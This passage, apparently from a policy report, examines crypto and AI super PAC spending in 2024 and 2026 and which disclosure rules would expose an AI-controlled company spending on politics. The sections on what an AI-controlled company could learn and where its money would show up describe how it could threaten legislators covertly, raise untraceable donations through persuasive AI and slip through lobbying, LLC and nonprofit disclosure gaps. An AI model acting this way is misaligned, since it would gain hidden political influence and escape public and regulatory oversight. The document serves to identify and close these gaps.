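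Fowler and colleagues made this comparison for Congress, governorships and state legislatures. They also checked whether a donor's shares rose during Senate campaigns when its candidate's chances improved. They found no evidence that companies benefited, even where a benefit seemed most likely. An earlier study, Pat Akey's *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (2015), found returns about 3% higher for companies that backed the winners of close special elections. Fowler and colleagues covered far more elections, so their result probably deserves more weight.

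The result does not rule out gains for larger donors. A senator who would do nothing for a corporate PAC's $5,000 might help a super PAC that spent $10 million. Small favours would also not show up in a large company's share price. An exemption worth $10 million a year could transform the storage company, but investors in a company the size of Amazon would not notice it. A company whose candidate loses can also hire a lobbyist who knows the winner.

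### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent much more. Its main backers are the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million across 67 congressional seats in 2024, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Cooper, an industry critic writing in The American Prospect, gives a figure of $245 million, which presumably includes money for other purposes.

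The largest share, $40.1 million, went to the Ohio Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who held the seat, chaired the committee responsible for digital assets and was sceptical of the industry. He lost to Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". The industry also spent about $10 million each on supporting two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who both won.

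In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value. The House also passed the Clarity Act, a broader law on crypto markets that the crypto industry wanted even more. The industry's election spending seemed to have won it a friendly Congress.

But other explanations fit the same events. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by about eleven, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate. Trump had promised to help the industry, and his party won the Senate as well as the presidency. The House had passed an earlier crypto market bill in May 2024, with 71 Democratic votes. Brown's defeat came months later and can't have influenced that vote, but Fairshake's money may have, since the group already had a large fund by then.

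Brown ran in Ohio again in 2026 and won a special election against Jon Husted, the Republican who held JD Vance's old seat. The Senate had blocked the Clarity Act in September, and Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026) reported that Fairshake committed $30 million against Brown days later. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the race in all, including over $40 million supporting Husted, according to Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026).

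The industry spent about $24 million more against the same politician in the same state and got the opposite result. The opponent and the national mood had changed. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in 2026, which seems to have mattered more than the advertising. Fairshake therefore seems less responsible for the 2024 result than it did at the time.

### Frightening legislators

Fairshake's supporters might reply that beating Brown was never the main purpose. After the 2024 election, Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). If other legislators believed him, the industry could gain their votes without spending money on their races.

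Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* that an interest group can influence a politician by threatening to fund the opponent. If the politician gives way, the group never has to pay. Its recorded spending then understates its influence, which would help explain Tullock's puzzle about why companies spend so little.

The theory is plausible but very hard to test. When a threat succeeds, a legislator quietly drops a bill or votes differently, and there is no payment to count. A good test would compare legislators who faced a threat with similar ones who didn't, but Fairshake threatened all of Congress at once, so there is no unthreatened group to compare.

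A threat also has to be believable and depend on how the legislator votes. Fairshake did not meet the second condition in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'*, Gallego complained that Fairshake attacked Brown but left alone Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who had voted against the industry's bill. A senator might conclude that Fairshake cared more about party than about votes on crypto. The criticism was especially awkward because Gallego had himself benefited from the industry's money.

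The Clarity Act failed in the Senate even though crypto groups had raised about $260 million for the elections, which shows that fear of election spending has limits. Senate Democrats said they couldn't support a bill that let Trump profit personally from the industry, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink*. Even so, the lobby group Stand With Crypto counts 226 of the representatives elected in 2026 as friendly to the industry, which would be a majority of the House.

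### What a win rate leaves out

Fairshake described 2026 as a success. It told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

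A donor can get a high win rate without changing any results. Suppose a super PAC backs 48 candidates, 40 in safe seats with a 98% chance of winning and eight in races that could go either way. Even if its money had no effect, it could expect about 39 wins in the safe seats and four in the others, or 43 out of 48. Leading the Future's actual record was 41 wins out of 48.

By White's count, safe seats made up 61% of the contests that crypto and AI super PACs entered in 2026 but only 18% of their spending. The candidates these groups favoured lost nine of the first twelve competitive November races with a result.

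Spending on a safe seat can still benefit the donor. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats. A representative who was going to win anyway might be grateful for the help and be more willing to meet the donor's lobbyist. A win rate doesn't measure whether the money bought such access.

### The AI groups in 2026

The two AI networks reported very different records. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own account, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These figures come from a syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried before two of Leading the Future's races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, had results.

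The spending totals look different in Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, which track independent expenditures in federal races.

| | Widely reported figure | Figure based on FEC records |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, total | At least $54 million | $37.3 million |
| Public First, total | Over $63 million | About $24 million by 26 October |
| Against Alex Bores | About $8 million | $8.2 million |
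| For Bores | About $15 million, from Public First | About $13 million from Public First, nearly $19 million from all AI groups |
| For Darline Graham | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | $5.2 million |

Leading the Future's $37.3 million is easy to confirm. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* repeats TechCrunch's figure of $27.4 million for the primaries, and the network spent roughly $10 million more on the general election. The other $17 million or so could include salaries, consultants and state races, which the FEC total leaves out. For example, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

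Public First's total is harder to account for. Subtracting Leading the Future's share from Sledge's $50.7 million total for the primaries leaves about $23 million for Public First. Citation Needed's *Networks* had recorded $20.8 million by July, which is consistent with that estimate. Public First had added only $1.1 million in general-election races by 26 October, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarises Sledge's analysis. It may have spent some of the remaining $39 million or so later, or given it to other committees. It gave $3 million to one that supported Scott Wiener, a Californian who won a House seat. Much of the rest probably went through its nonprofit, whose spending is harder to see.

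### Alex Bores

Over half of Public First's recorded spending went to one Democratic primary, held in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores lost that primary. Leading the Future had made him its first target because he co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

Money alone does not explain the result well, because AI groups spent more than twice as much helping Bores as opposing him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him. Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler endorsed the winner, Micah Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%.

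The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him better known and letting him run as the industry's enemy. Bores said the spending raised the profile of AI as an issue. Nobody can tell from one election whether he would have done better or worse without the attacks.

Leading the Future gained little in policy. The RAISE Act was already law, and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Before the vote, White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, and that the groups mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Those candidates could have learned from the race that an AI safety law can bring $19 million in support as well as $8 million in attacks.

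### Darline Graham and the other November races

Leading the Future spent more backing Darline Graham, South Carolina's Republican senator, than any other general-election candidate. The network spent $5.2 million on her, according to FEC records. Early reports gave a lower figure, probably because some late filings had not arrived. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) attributes $2.51 million of the spending to Building the Future, and American Mission spent the rest.

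Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Her loss was a big surprise because Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Republicans lost across the country, including many whom no AI group supported, so the AI money wasn't necessarily to blame. But $5 million wasn't enough for her to win in a bad year for her party. Two other candidates supported by American Mission also lost: Aaron Flint in Montana, on whom it spent $590,428, and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

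Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. It spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who co-wrote the state's AI law. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in a Republican primary, but he lost in November to the Democrat who held the seat. The national swing again explains much of the difference.

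Some winners have disappointed their backers. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, whom the network helped with $1.1 million in Utah, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received almost $600,000 in support, was closer to the network's position when he stressed American innovation and competitiveness. These are statements rather than votes, and politicians who publicly favour some regulation may still help a donor with the details of a bill.

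Leading the Future may achieve its goals even if its candidates pass no legislation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. An industry that mainly wants to prevent new rules therefore needs only 41 senators to oppose them, and those senators can have different reasons. Defenders of existing law have the same advantage in lobbying.

### When the public dislikes the donor

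Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

This hostility seems to have changed how the AI groups spent. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had $34 million in cash at that point and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was and no longer wanted to be prominent in close races.

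The network said instead that it held back in November because money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate known. The research supports this, so the network might have held back even without a backlash. Its donors' behaviour is better evidence of a backlash than its restraint in November. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give another $25 million but withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, an investor who had given $500,000, said he wouldn't donate again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

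The backlash also weakens super PACs' threats against legislators. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, said that members of Congress would be more frightened of voters than of pro-AI spending. Jacquez works for a progressive advocacy group and had reason to hope this was true, but his reasoning is sound. A threat to run attack advertisements works only if the legislator fears the advertisements more than voters' anger at giving in. Threats would meet less resistance on subjects few voters care about, such as the tax treatment of servers.

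### What an AI-controlled company could take from this

If an AI-controlled company ran the storage business, spending on a November Senate race would probably waste its money. A few hundred thousand dollars would be a small share of the total spent, and the result would depend mostly on the national mood. A state legislative primary would be a better use of the money, because few people vote in one, outside groups often ignore it, and some of the laws that matter most to the company, such as a rule that a person must approve large contracts, are state laws. But the company would still need the winner to remember its support and a majority of other legislators to agree.

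A company could threaten legislators while keeping its role secret, because a legislator has to know which vote will bring an attack but not who is paying for it. A super PAC that campaigns for cheaper electricity, for example, could make its demands clear without drawing attention to its donors. The company could benefit from legislators' fear of the super PAC without anyone asking who made the company's decisions.

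An AI-controlled company would also lack one of the restraints that affected Leading the Future. Brockman's colleagues objected, and he listened to them. LoPucki argued that algorithms, unlike people, are not restrained by shame. An AI-controlled company might have employees who object, but its controller would have no friendships or reputation at work to lose, so their objections would matter only if resignations would hurt the business.

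### Could persuasion replace money?

An AI system might also need less money if it could persuade people better than campaigns do. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The paper is a preprint, but it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, and it measures donations as well as opinions.

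Conversations with chatbots can also change voters' views of candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect compared with those of political advertising, and the study used much weaker models than today's.

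People in experiments have agreed to take part, but a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and those most willing to discuss politics with a stranger may have already decided. Chen, Kalla and colleagues included the cost of reaching people and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. However, they thought ordinary methods were much easier to expand.

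If a newer system were three times as persuasive in each conversation, the cost of persuading a voter would fall to between $16 and $25. Persuading the 1,000 people in the primary example would cost $16,000 to $25,000 instead of $100,000. The company would still have to find enough undecided voters willing to talk, which would be difficult in an electorate of 50,000. Other campaigns could also use similar systems, and voters who had heard from several chatbots might not believe any of them.

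The donation result may matter more than the results on opinions. A system that is unusually good at asking for money could raise it from thousands of people for a super PAC whose aims it shared. The company's revenue would then no longer limit the campaign. Federal rules restrict a company's use of its resources to collect gifts for candidates, but a super PAC may raise unlimited sums. The donors would be real people giving their own money, and the super PAC's reports would not show that an AI system had persuaded them.

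## Which disclosure rules would reveal an AI controller

Organisations that spend money on American politics appear in several sets of records. Lobbyists report to Congress, political committees report to the FEC, and nonprofits file tax returns that anyone can read. For a short time, most small companies also had to tell the Treasury which people owned or controlled them.

A disclosure rule can expose an AI-controlled company only if the company does something that triggers a filing, the rule requires the filing to identify whoever controls the company, and someone checks that information in time for it to matter. Federal rules often put a company's name in a public file within a few months, but none requires an ordinary American company to state publicly who makes its decisions.

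### Lobbying reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid attempts to influence Congress and senior executive branch officials. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and a company with its own lobbyists must register if its lobbying costs more than $16,000 a quarter. These thresholds come from the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, and rise with inflation every four years. A firm has 45 days to register after a client hires it to contact officials. It must then report within 20 days of the end of each quarter, and Congress puts the filings online.

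If the storage company hired a lobbying firm, the firm would have to name the company as its client, list the lobbyists and the issues they worked on, and report its fees to the nearest $10,000. The firm would not have to name the company's owner or the person who gave the firm instructions.

The act sometimes requires lobbyists to name the organisations behind a client. The registration must list as an affiliate any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps to plan or supervise it. It must also list any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of the client or directs a substantial part of its activities. In the guidance's example, a client belongs to a foreign company, which belongs to a second foreign company, which belongs to a third, and the lobbying firm must list all three. Congress therefore already requires lobbyists to find out who controls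 a client, but only when the controller might be foreign.

An AI controller would not count as an affiliate or a foreign entity. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, which reproduces the wording of the act, defines an organisation as any "person or entity other than an individual". The act's list of persons and entities includes companies, associations, unions and governments, and an AI system is none of these. If another company held the rights to the AI system and helped to plan the lobbying, the disclosure would have to list that company, perhaps under a name nobody recognised.

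Trade associations reveal less because the association itself is the client. A member is listed as an affiliate only if it pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards lobbying and takes an active part in directing it. Sitting on the committee that plans the lobbying counts as taking an active part, but paying dues, attending the annual meeting and answering an occasional technical question do not. An association can also avoid listing most of its active members in the registration if it names them on its public website.

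### When the AI system contacts officials itself

The act defines a lobbyist as "any individual who is employed or retained by a client" for pay, who contacts officials more than once and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. A federal appeals court relied on that decision in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) to hold that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law. An AI system that runs a company also does not work for pay.

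This matters because the U.S. Code's *Registration of lobbyists* places the duty to register on the lobbyist or the organisation that employs one. If the storage company's AI system wrote to every member of a Senate committee and no human lobbyist took part, the company would probably have no duty to register, however much the campaign cost. In a similar example from the guidance, involving people, a law firm earns more than $3,500 from lobbying for a client but does not have to register, because neither of its two lawyers meets the definition of a lobbyist. One contacts officials but spends too little time on lobbying, and the other spends enough time but contacts nobody.

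A prosecutor could read the act more broadly, because it defines a lobbying contact as any communication to an official on a client's behalf, including an electronic one, without specifying who writes it. If an employee approved and sent the AI system's letters, the prosecutor could call that employee the lobbyist. But the employee would still have to meet the 20% test. A full-time employee who spent two days a week drafting letters would meet it, but would no longer do so if an AI system drafted the same letters and approving them took an hour. AI could therefore also reduce what lobbying reports reveal about companies run by people.

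If the company employed even one person who counted as a lobbyist, it would have to report all of its lobbying costs, including research by staff who are not lobbyists. Those costs would presumably include running the AI system, but the company would report only a single total.

The act doesn't cover some of the work that AI does most cheaply. Written comments on a proposed regulation don't count as lobbying contacts, so a company could submit a thousand without registering. The act also excludes spending on advertisements that ask citizens to contact their representatives.

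A congressional aide who takes a call from a lobbyist may ask who the client is and whether the caller has registered, and the caller must answer. No rule requires the caller to disclose that the client has no human in charge, or that the caller is itself an AI system. After his early test of a language model as a lobbyist, Nay asked how Congress should amend the disclosure laws but did not answer the question. A simple amendment would require a company to register once its lobbying costs pass the threshold, whether people or software do the work. It could also require a separate count of contacts made by AI systems. The storage company would then appear in the lobbying disclosures, but they would still not show who controlled it.

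Congressional officials check lobbying reports for missing or inconsistent information and ask for corrections, but they cannot punish anyone. The US attorney's office in Washington enforces the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Violations can bring civil fines of up to $200,000, and corrupt ones up to five years in prison. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the office received 12,391 referrals about lobbyists who had failed to file reports for the years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025 the office had closed about 46% of them after the lobbyists filed. That rate has improved recently, but it covers only cases in which somebody noticed a missing report. Officials would have no reason to question a complete report for a client with no human in charge.

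### What super PACs report

A super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, and the FEC publishes the super PAC's reports soon after receiving them. Some super PACs report monthly, by the 20th of the following month. Others report quarterly in election years but only twice in other years, so a gift they receive in January of an odd-numbered year may not become public until the end of July.

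Spending reports are due much sooner. A group that spends $10,000 on independent expenditures in a race must report it within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. But these reports don't list a super PAC's donors, so voters may learn within two days that a super PAC has attacked a senator and find out who paid only after they have voted. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) describes super PACs that form and spend late in a race, which makes the delay in disclosure more useful to their donors.

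When the donor is an LLC, FEC rules sometimes require the names of the people behind it. If the LLC is taxed as a partnership, the gift counts as coming from both the LLC and its members. If it has a single human member and has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation, the gift counts as that member's own. The LLC must tell the recipient how to divide the gift. Several FEC commissioners wrote in 2022 that these rules cover gifts to super PACs as well as to candidates. A gift from an LLC that has chosen corporate taxation appears under the company's name alone.

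These rules do not seem to account for an LLC with no members. Unless an LLC chooses to be taxed as a corporation, tax law treats it as part of its owner if it has one and as a partnership if it has several, and there is no category for an LLC with no owners. Bayern's company would have no members to name, and if it chose corporate taxation it would not have to name any. Either way, a super PAC's report would contain only the company's name. The best chance of discovery would come earlier, if the super PAC's treasurer asked for the members' names and the company replied that it had none, in which case a careful treasurer would probably consult a lawyer before depositing the cheque.

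Readers may also learn little from a real company's name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Perplexity gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. Most LLC names are not so easy to connect with a parent company.

### Whose money is it?

The ban on straw donors also covers gifts to super PACs. If someone put $500,000 into a new LLC so that the LLC could give it to a super PAC in its own name, that could break the law.

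The storage company's gift would be different because the company would be giving its own money, earned from customers for a service, under its own name. An AI system owns nothing and is not a person under the statute, which weakens the argument that it is the true donor because it made the decision. The ban concerns the source of the money and does not require the donor to disclose who decided to give it.

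The ban on giving money in another's name would still limit an AI system that controlled several companies, as LoPucki expects some to do. If one company supplied money for another to give in its own name, the gift could be unlawful. But ten companies could each give $50,000 from their own sales. Those gifts could all be lawful, and the donors would appear unrelated in the super PAC's report. The same would be true if one person owned all ten companies and the company names did not reveal the connection, unless the LLC rules required disclosure of the owner's name.

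### Gifts to nonprofits

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, and let the public see it. The return lists the group's income, officers, larger grants and political spending. It is due four and a half months after the financial year ends, or six months later if the group requests an extension. The return covering a gift made in January can therefore be filed more than 22 months after the gift.

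The public copy never had to name the donors, but these groups used to have to give the IRS the name and address of anyone who gave $5,000 or more. The Treasury dropped that requirement in 2018. A federal court reversed the change because the government had not let the public comment on it, and the Treasury made it again through a formal rule in May 2020. It argued that the IRS didn't need the names to administer the tax law and that collecting them risked leaks. Groups must still keep the names and give them to the IRS if it asks during an audit, so investigators can identify donors even though voters can't.

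A nonprofit that buys campaign advertisements itself must also report to the FEC. It has to name people who gave more than $200 to influence elections, but not those who gave for its general work. Donors can therefore usually stay anonymous by not attaching instructions to their money.

Donors to the AI networks can stay anonymous by giving through a nonprofit. Transformer found that Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, had passed at least $5.5 million to the network's super PACs. Anthropic, its only disclosed donor, had ruled out using its gift for election spending, so the $5.5 million came from donors the public could not identify. The six people who gave directly to the super PACs were named publicly. One of them, Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard".

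He is right, and both sides do it. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs but funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that can keep its other donors private. Transformer, which covers both networks, considers Public First Action's arrangement worse because the money goes on to super PACs, which would otherwise have to name its source. If an AI-controlled company had given part of the $5.5 million, nobody outside the group could tell, and the group itself might not know that an AI controlled the company.

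### The ownership reports that companies no longer file

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 came closest to a general requirement that American companies disclose who controls them. To stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies, it required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. The reports went to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which could share them with investigators but not with the public. They might therefore have helped police find an AI-controlled company, but voters would not have seen them.

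It would not have worked perfectly for the police either. Senior officers count as exercising substantial control, so a human signatory with the title of manager would probably have been listed as a beneficial owner. The act excludes people who act on behalf of "another individual", but an AI system is not an individual, so the exclusion would not clearly apply. A memberless LLC without officers would have had nobody to report, though a blank form would at least have looked odd, because FinCEN assumed in its guidance that every company had at least one beneficial owner.

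American companies no longer have to file beneficial ownership reports with FinCEN. The original rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report. FinCEN also plans to delete the information Americans have already reported.

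Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the change "a victory for common sense and American small businesses" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business Owners* (2026). The reporting requirement did burden millions of shops and family firms, which had to learn about a new form and faced penalties if they ignored it. Very few of them were hiding anything, but the exemption also covers those that were.

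The courts may yet restore the duty. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that upheld the act, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. Their main argument is that Congress never authorised the Treasury to excuse more than 99.9% of the companies the act covered, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). Pinner's *Corporate Transparency Unwind Is Illegal, County Attys Say* (2026) reports that county attorneys from Arizona and Minnesota made a similar argument to a federal court in Washington in November.

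The Treasury relies on a clause that lets it exempt any class of company whose reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to investigators. The clause is broad, but it seems unlikely that Congress meant to let an official cut the law's coverage from 32 million companies to 20,000. The exemption stands for now. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) adds that the states have asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting the data companies have already reported, and that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. If the states win after the data is deleted, companies would have to report again.

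When a company opens an account, the bank must still generally identify its main owners and one person with significant responsibility for running it. Bisanz and colleagues report that FinCEN still considers this important but must revise the rule to fit the narrower reporting requirement. These records are also private, and they too would name a human signatory if the company had offered one.

### Where $2 million would show up

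Suppose an AI-controlled LLC runs the storage business, has a human signatory and is taxed as a corporation. On 1 March of an election year, it hires a lobbying firm for $50,000 a quarter, or $300,000 over six quarters. That day it also pays $200,000 to a trade association, $500,000 to a super PAC and $1 million to a 501(c)(4). The LLC attends the association's meetings but does not help direct its lobbying, and it gives the 501(c)(4) no instructions about elections.

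| Payment | What the public could find after one month | What the public could find after eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying firm, $300,000 | Possibly nothing, since the firm has until 15 April to register | The company's name, the lobbyists, the issues and about $50,000 in each of six quarterly reports |
| Trade association, $200,000 | Nothing about the payment | The association's total lobbying costs, but not the company's name unless the association publishes a list of members |
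| Super PAC, $500,000 | Advertisements the super PAC has bought, but usually not its new donors | The company's name and address, and the date and amount of the gift |
| 501(c)(4), $1 million | Nothing about the gift | Perhaps nothing, since the tax return may not be due until the twentieth month. When it appears, it may show a $1 million gift without a name |

A Senate vote on the company's exemption in the last week of March might come before the public could connect the company with any of the money. After eighteen months, a diligent reporter could connect it with $800,000 of the $2 million. The reporter would know what the company lobbied on and which super PAC it supported, but would find no sign of an AI controller.

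The reporter would next look up the company. If it was a Delaware LLC, its formation papers would not have to name any member or manager. They would name a registered agent, which is often a business that accepts legal papers for thousands of companies. The reporter might find the human signatory through a lease, a lawsuit or a website, but that person could truthfully confirm that they worked for the company.

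### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC's staff would still publish the super PAC's report in this example, but nobody could currently authorise an investigation if the report were false. The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to open investigations, impose fines, write rules or issue formal advice. It has had fewer than four since the beginning of May 2025. One commissioner left for a job in the White House in January 2025, Donald Trump removed another weeks later, and a third resigned at the end of April. A fourth left in October, leaving two commissioners, both Democrats.

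In the year before it lost its quorum, the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties, according to CBS News. It has not resolved a case since. The number of pending cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year. Adav Noti of Campaign Legal Center, a former FEC lawyer whose organisation has complaints before the commission, told CBS News that the paralysis has encouraged more "boundary-pushing".

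The commission also cannot advise people who want to obey the law. A Republican congresswoman asked whether she could use campaign money for childcare, and the commission could not answer. A company that asked how to report a gift from an LLC without members would not get an answer either.

The FEC may soon regain its quorum. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports that a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on 1 December 2026, and that the full Senate seems likely to confirm them before Democrats take control in January. The commission would then have two members from each party. Any enforcement action requires four votes, so a single commissioner could block it. Nearly a third of the pending cases are close to the five-year limit for bringing them, and the agency has lost many experienced staff.

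The Justice Department can still prosecute deliberate violations, and people who file complaints can ask a court to order the FEC to act on them. But a prosecutor needs some evidence of a crime, and the storage company's FEC filings would be accurate.

### Tracing the money further back

Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act, which voters passed in 2022 with about 72% of the vote, is one of the strongest laws in the country on undisclosed political spending. It applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on advertising in statewide races, or $25,000 in others, during an election cycle. They must identify the original source of every contribution above $5,000, even if the money passed through several organisations. Before spending a donor's money, a group must tell the donor and allow 21 days to opt out. It must file its first report within five days of reaching the spending threshold.

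In the worked example, if the 501(c)(4) spent the company's $1 million on Arizona campaign advertisements, the act would require it to name the company, probably before the election. The tracing would end there, because the act treats a business's income from trade, like a person's own money, as an original source. The company earned the money by selling storage, so it is the original source, and the group would not have to ask who controls it. The act is therefore better at tracing money through chains of nonprofits than at revealing who controls a donor with its own customers.

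The Arizona law has also survived several court challenges. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a challenge by conservative groups, and the state court of appeals upheld the dismissal in 2024. A federal judge dismissed a separate First Amendment case the same year. By 2025 the Arizona Supreme Court had taken up the state case, which also relies on the state constitution's protection of "private affairs". The federal Constitution has no equivalent clause, so a ruling on that ground would have little bearing on whether other states could copy the law.

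The DISCLOSE Act, versions of which Democrats have introduced since 2010, would bring a similar approach to federal elections. Recent versions would require companies, unions and nonprofits that spend $10,000 or more on campaigns to report within 24 hours and to name donors who gave at least $10,000. They would also require many private companies that spend on campaigns to list their beneficial owners, which Arizona's law does not do. A company with a human signatory might list that person, but a memberless LLC would have nobody to list. A blank entry in a public report would attract more attention than one in a confidential Treasury database.

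The bill came closest to passing in 2010, when the House passed it and it fell one vote short in the Senate. In September 2022 the Senate voted 49 to 49 on whether to debate it, eleven votes short of the 60 required. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so the bill will probably get another vote, but it would still need Republican support in the Senate and the president's signature.

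Britain collects more information about its companies. Each must have at least one human director, and a public register lists the people with significant control over it. Since November 2025 the government has been phasing in compulsory identity checks for both groups. In July 2025 it also proposed "know your donor" checks, which would make political parties assess the risk that a donor was passing on someone else's money. A company would have to show that it had earned enough in Britain or Ireland to fund its donation. That would stop a shell company from donating, but a profitable storage business would easily meet this requirement.

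European Union rules come closest to requiring companies to disclose who controls them. Under a regulation that has applied in full since October 2025, political advertisements must identify who paid for them and, where relevant, the "entity ultimately controlling the sponsor". The regulation covers advertisements about legislation as well as elections. But an AI system is not a legal entity, so a company controlled by one could leave the controlling entity blank or name another company. Fewer advertisements now carry this information because Google and Meta, which considered the rules unworkable, stopped carrying political advertising in the EU. Separate rules cover lobbyists' meetings with officials.

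### A named human decision-maker

All these laws would identify a company, its money or its owners. Legislators could instead require a company to identify a person who decides how it spends money on politics. Before a company spent more than, say, $50,000 in a year on lobbying or elections, someone would have to prove their identity and sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that they controlled the spending.

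The founder who had Claude file his company's papers could sign this in a few minutes, but a memberless LLC could not sign it. The rule would make the most difference to an AI-controlled company with a human signatory, who can now sign the company's papers without saying anything false but would then have to commit a crime or refuse to sign. Bayern imagined a lawyer on retainer who would respond to lawsuits for such a company, and a lawyer who signed falsely would risk their career.

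Checking a signatory's identity is easy, but it shows only that the person exists, not that they decide anything. A rule that used the word "decide" would also be hard to apply, because a person who approves whatever an AI system recommends has made a decision in some sense. A better test would be whether the person can cancel the payment, change or switch off the AI system, and take the company's profits. Someone with those powers is in control, even if they rarely use them. Bayern's account of when an owner keeps control rests on similar powers. An auditor could look for evidence of these powers in the operating agreement, the bank's instructions and the contract for the company's computers.

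Federal law bars foreign nationals from taking part in an American company's decisions about election spending, so there is precedent for regulating who makes these decisions as well as who owns the company. Investigators usually learn of a violation from emails or witnesses, but if an AI system made the decision, its logs might be the only evidence, and the system might be able to alter them.

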